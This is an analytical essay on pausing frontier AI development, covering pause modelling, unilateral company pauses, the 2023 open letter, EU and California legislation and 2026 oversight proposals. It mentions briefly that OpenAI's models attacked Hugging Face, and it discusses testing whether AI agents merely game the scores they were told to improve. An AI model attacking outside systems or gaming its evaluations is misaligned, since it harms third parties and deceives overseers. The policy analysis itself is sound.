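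In another version of the model, people don't know how dangerous the AI is and learn from tests. Bostrom assumed that researchers run a new test each time they reduce the risk by another fifth, and that more dangerous systems fail more often. In the scenario with AGI five years away and 10% progress a year, testing lengthened the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cut the risk at launch from about 15% to 11.5%. In another scenario, in which AGI already existed, testing shortened the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and left the risk slightly higher. People did better with tests in all eight scenarios, because they could delay dangerous systems longer without also holding back safe ones. This supports Carlsmith's idea of approving each step, provided decision-makers act on the results.

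### Companies that stop on their own

A single company could pause without waiting for a treaty. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposed that a leading company stop training frontier models and perhaps stop smaller-scale research into new capabilities. The company would move staff to alignment and products rather than dismiss them, and resume training if its pause didn't lead others to stop. It could define the pause to fit its existing teams, which would disrupt other work less than a definition negotiated with competitors.

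Such a pause could be productive if companies moved staff to safety research, as the example of early and late pauses shows. Staff who moved to products instead would do little for alignment directly, although the income could pay for more research. If 60% of a company's staff had been working on new capabilities and 10% on safety, moving all the capabilities staff to safety would raise safety's share to 70%. If half of them went to products and the rest to safety, the share would be 40%.

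Irving was replying to the blogger Scott Siskind, who writes as Scott Alexander. Alexander had criticised the idea that companies should stop, regardless of what their competitors do, and warn the public. He called this SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"). *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply saying that Alexander would most like everyone, including governments, to agree on a pause, and that his second choice is a pause among the companies that take alignment most seriously.

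If there is no global pause, Alexander would fall back on what he calls Plan C. The companies that take alignment most seriously would try to get as far ahead of the others as possible. Just before AI became really dangerous, they would stop and put all their effort into making one system safe. They would release it at the last moment before a less careful competitor caught up.

Plan C makes good use of time because the pause comes late and everyone works on safety. Bostrom also found this kind of pause relatively attractive, because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But it can last only as long as the lead. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) argued that Anthropic seems to be following a similar plan and will probably have less than a month to use this way.

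Suppose a company in the earlier example has a one-month lead and puts everyone on safety, with AI making research ten times as fast. If output rises with the square root of staff and chips, the company completes about 32 units of research. That is over three times what it would complete in an ordinary month at that stage, but it can't finish any experiment that takes longer than a month. And if racing for the lead brought dangerous AI three months closer, the company lost about 30 units of research it would otherwise have done, so the plan would have achieved almost nothing.

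Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected on broader grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argued that Plan C is in practice the same as the cruder view that America should race ahead because its side are the good guys. He wanted people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. If every company that trusts itself races for a lead, they all reach advanced AI sooner and none gains much of a lead.

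Alexander could reply that less careful companies will race anyway, so it is better for a careful one to be ahead when AI becomes dangerous. Whether that holds depends on how much the careful companies speed up the others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agreed with Alexander that a global pause would be best but might well not happen. But he thought stopping unilaterally in a reasonable way would probably help even if everyone later had to fall back on Plan C, though he wasn't sure.

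Elsewhere, Siskind asked whether supporters of a pause had a plan for using it. He imagined a past in which nobody had discussed alignment and AI progress was one to five years slower as a result, and thought people would not have used the extra years strategically. That is probably right, but such a world would have had no alignment researchers, whereas a pause now would start with a whole field of them.

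### How long might it take?

If Lifland and the AI Futures Project are right that making AI very safe would take many years, a one-year pause could produce plenty of good research without solving the problem. Supporters of a long halt argue that nobody knows how hard alignment is and that a mistake could be impossible to undo, so governments should prepare for a long pause even if a short one might be enough. One group that has proposed a treaty wrote that a pause of around five years might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short.

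Some critics accept that a pause might have to last decades, but not that it must. They point out that researchers need money, computing power and capable AI systems besides time, so a long ban on AI research could give them more time but slow their work. In the ten-week example from the start, a tenfold speed-up would finish twenty weeks of work in two. That works only if AI can speed up every step, including judging the results.

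Carlsmith also warned against setting the bar for ending a pause too high, for instance by waiting for a mathematical proof or near-universal agreement that the next AI will be safe. Other dangers continue during a pause, and at some point they may outweigh the benefit of another year of research.

The first year of a pause could provide much better evidence about how long it should last. Researchers could hide known failures in test models, have AI agents look for them without telling them what the failures are, and check whether the agents' fixes still work on a more capable existing model. If the agents did well, and people could reliably tell good fixes from bad ones, a pause of a year or two might achieve a great deal. If the agents improved only the scores they had been told to improve, the AI Futures Project's estimate of many years would look more plausible.

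## Would governments use an AI pause?

A pause would give governments time to write laws, hire experts and negotiate with each other. But laws usually take years, and the slowdowns AI companies have tried so far lasted weeks. Governments might not use a longer pause if they no longer felt a need to hurry.

### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with dangerous technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter, which thousands of people signed, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

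Laboratories and outside experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety rules for advanced AI. The signatories also wanted developers to help policymakers speed up work on:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of the most capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated material
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm
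- public money for safety research
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

No laboratory paused. It isn't clear that six months would have bought much time anyway. Later that year, a group of people worried about AI held a debate on pausing, and the organisers could find nobody to defend a simple six-month halt, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. Most of them thought companies needed longer than that to prepare their next big model, so a halt might not have delayed it at all. (OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that the company was not yet training GPT-5.)

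Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the time. Models then could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying their alignment seemed like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to a pause for alignment research, but a much weaker one to a pause for the work listed above, since a government doesn't need an advanced model to hire inspectors or settle who pays for harm.

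### What governments did without a pause

Governments did a good deal in the rest of 2023.

| Month | Measure | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| July | Seven American companies promise the White House to test models before release | Always voluntary |
| August | China's rules for public generative AI services take effect | Still in force |
| October | President Biden orders companies to report their largest training runs and safety tests | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
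| November | 28 countries and the EU sign a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England | Never binding |
| November | Britain sets up an AI Safety Institute to test models | Still operating, as the AI Security Institute |
| November | The United States announces a similar institute | Renamed in June 2025, with more emphasis on standards and innovation |
| December | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act | In force, with some duties postponed |

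This is a rough baseline for what governments do while AI development continues. The letter may have caused a little of it, but Britain was already planning a taskforce on large AI models, and the EU had been working on its AI law for two years.

Only two of the seven measures came within six months of the letter, and one of those was a set of promises. Biden's order came seven months after the letter and lasted less than 15 months. A president can issue an order much faster than a legislature can pass a law, but the next president can revoke it in a day.

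Progress on the letter's list has also been uneven. The EU now has a regulator for the largest models and requires companies to report them, and Britain funds a lot of safety research. The European Commission proposed AI liability rules in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025.

### How long a law takes

The EU AI Act is the most ambitious attempt so far to regulate AI. The Commission's original proposal had no rules for *general-purpose models* (those that can do many different tasks, like the one behind ChatGPT). OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the European Parliament added rules for such models to its version of the Act in June 2023.

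| Step | Date | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | 0 |
| Parliament adopts its version | June 2023 | 26 |
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 39 |
| Duties on general-purpose models begin | August 2025 | 51 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 63 |
| Duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring, begin | December 2027 | 79 |
| Duties on high-risk AI inside products begin | August 2028 | 87 |

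The European Commission can now evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Companies with the most advanced models must take measures against risks including cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

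It has few people to do this with. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). National governments were further behind. They had until August 2025 to name a contact point for enforcement, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission they had done so (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news report).

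Gao also quotes Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complaining that the EU learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post. Companies must report serious incidents, but it is unclear which ones count. OpenAI did not report an earlier incident in May, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, perhaps partly because of that uncertainty.

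The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them (SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). One reason was that companies still lacked the technical standards they needed to comply (Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). A fixed date and two years' notice had not been enough to get the standards written.

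The approaching deadline did prompt legislators to act. After a failed attempt in April, Parliament and the member states agreed on the postponement in May. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the postponed duties would have applied (Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*). The law took eight months, even though its main purpose was to allow more time.

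California was quicker. In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In January 2025, Wiener introduced a narrower bill, which required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect in January 2026, 12 months after Wiener introduced it and 23 months after he introduced the first bill.

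Congress has not passed a comparable law. In 2025 some Republicans backed a provision that would have blocked state AI laws for ten years without putting federal rules in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

### Weeks against years

The companies' 2026 slowdowns and the six-month pause proposed in 2023 are all shorter than the EU's full process, and even California's.

A pause only has to cover the difference between the time a government needs to prepare and the time it already has, because the government can also work before and after the pause. Suppose a government needs 24 months to pass a law and hire inspectors, and dangerous AI is 21 months away. A three-month delay would be just enough, but six weeks would be too short. If dangerous AI were only a year away, the government would need a full year of delay.

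A drop in legislators' pace matters a lot when the shortfall is small. If the delay leads legislators in this example to work at 80% of their earlier pace, they need 30 months instead of 24, so the delay has to be nine months instead of three.

A shorter delay can still help officials finish work that is nearly done. Six more weeks might let an agency finish testing a particular model or publish guidance it has already drafted, but won't get a divided legislature to agree on who should be liable for an AI agent's crimes.

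### What people want the time for in 2026

The 2026 proposals differ mainly in what governments and companies would do first. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the US government. They thought the world might need "the option to buy time" for security and oversight but lacked the tools to slow all the leading companies together. They wanted the government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

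A government that declared a pause now would struggle to tell whether companies were obeying it, so it makes sense to prepare first. The people building tools to check compliance would have to do most of their work before any slowdown began.

That work is at an early stage. In June, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal oversight, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined OpenAI's. OpenAI's plan was much more detailed about overriding state laws than about how to measure a model's abilities, where to set thresholds or who would do the assessments. The institute concluded that most of what the system would need to function did not yet exist, and that policymakers would have to build much of it.

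The same month, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. The legislation Amodei outlined in November has five parts:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test the models.
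3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency can lengthen the wait.
5. The government can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.

Here the delay is for examining each model, which fits the available time much better than passing a law would. It still requires enough examiners. If five companies each produced two such models a year and waited 75 days for each, about two models would be waiting at any moment on average. An office with 36 evaluators, like the EU's, could assign about 18 to each model, which seems workable if they are skilled and have the computing power they need. But Congress would have to pass the law first, and the waiting period cannot provide time for that.

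Amodei also describes companies' voluntary steps as a start on this framework, so evaluators could gain experience before Congress acts. They would learn how to inspect a company, though not what to do when one refuses. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. If Congress used a pause to override state laws and then failed to enforce its own, oversight could end up weaker.

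On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies could raise each limit after showing that their safeguards were good enough. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. OpenAI suggested measuring models partly by how well they predict text, but it did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

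In effect, OpenAI proposed a condition for leaving each stage, which the 2023 letter lacked. Governments and companies would have to settle the missing details before the limits could slow anyone, and a model might exceed a limit before they finished.

The AI Futures Project would pause AI research first and negotiate afterwards. Lifland argued that stopping as soon as possible would gain time and show China that the United States was serious. American officials would then try very hard to reach an international agreement. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

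The main objection is that China could catch up, as David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, and others argued in September. Amodei also thinks that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) replied in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies train their models partly on the output of American ones and could steal American methods. If the lead is six months and this effect halves China's pace, the pause could last 12 months before China caught up. Nobody knows how large the effect is. Either government could also hold up the talks for much longer than 12 months, as in arms control.

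Some critics object less to the proposals than to the people making them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the signatories asked the laboratories to negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify, but added that this should not replace government action.

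### Do governments act only when they are alarmed?

One argument against a pause is that legislators act when they are frightened, so a pause that made AI seem less threatening would remove their reason to act. Supporters of a pause reply that legislators can't write good rules in a panic and need time to build expertise and develop ways to check compliance. The record since 2023 provides some evidence for both arguments.

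The big bursts of activity did follow alarming news. The promises, orders and institutes of 2023 came after ChatGPT and GPT-4. The public was less alarmed in 2024 and 2025, when Newsom vetoed the first California bill, Trump revoked Biden's order and the Commission proposed its postponement. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and the employees' letter appeared within days or weeks. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that by September members of Congress were begging the House speaker to keep them in session to deal with AI.

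On 29 September, six companies signed an accord with Trump at the White House. The one-page document calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it. Urgency led politicians to act in about two months, but they mostly endorsed self-regulation. By early December, Congress had still not passed a law on frontier models.

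This pattern is weak evidence that alarm causes action. There are only two or three bursts of activity, and elections or changes of government could explain much of each. Berkowitz noted that the September rush came 51 days before the midterm elections, when legislators saw that they could win votes by cracking down on AI. Trump would probably have revoked Biden's order in 2025 no matter how worried the public was.

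There is also so much alarming AI news that some of it will precede almost anything. If it arrived at random, once every two months on average, the chance of finding some in the three months before any given law would be

$$1 - e^{-3/2} \approx 78\%.$$

Some measures also don't fit the pattern. The EU's enforcement powers began days after the Hugging Face attack, but legislators had chosen that date two years earlier. Newsom signed the second California bill in a fairly quiet year. In both cases, legislators had long been working on a bill that they could finish without a crisis.

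Another problem is that AI development did not slow in 2024 and 2025. People were less alarmed for other reasons, so those years can't show how governments would behave during a pause. A pause might even increase alarm, since a company that stops its own training signals that something is wrong. OpenAI's second pause was in force when the companies signed the White House accord, and it doesn't seem to have calmed anyone, though it was short and affected only one company.

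Voluntary promises may reduce governments' urgency more than slower AI would. After the accord, Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start". Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. If so, a pause that companies organised themselves could weaken the case for a law, even if the pause bought almost no time.

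The evidence that governments use extra time to build expertise is also mixed. Britain's institute has become a serious centre for testing models since 2023 without a pause. The EU allowed a year between the start of its duties on general-purpose models and the start of its power to enforce them, yet had only 36 evaluators at the end of that year. Most hiring can be done in parallel, so the EU could have had a bigger unit by August 2026 with a larger budget and better salaries.

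Verifying compliance with an agreement with China probably needs time more than money. Engineers would have to find ways to detect secret training, test them against people who try to cheat, and convince officials in both countries that the methods reveal no other secrets. Negotiators could draft some of the treaty in the meantime, but neither government is likely to sign before it trusts the checks. A pause of a year or two would be much more useful for developing these checks than for staffing an office, provided officials start at once.

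A pause could also make regulation more urgent if it lasted until the regulation was in place. In the 2023 debate, David Manheim, a researcher on risk policy, suggested pausing until governments had set up an agency to monitor frontier models. Companies that wanted to resume training would then have a strong reason to help set it up, much as biologists in 1974 had to finish their safety rules before resuming their experiments.

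If a pause were meant to last until an oversight agency was ready, AI companies would have a reason to accept a weak agency, and people who wanted AI stopped would have a reason never to finish building it. In a debate described by Astral Codex Ten, Nora Belrose expected the decision to lift a pause to become a political fight that had little to do with safety research, and Matthew Barnett feared that a temporary pause might drag on, as some earlier moratoria had. Legislators could reduce these risks by specifying before the pause what the agency must be able to do, such as detect a large secret training run in a trial, and by having someone other than the companies or their opponents judge whether it can.
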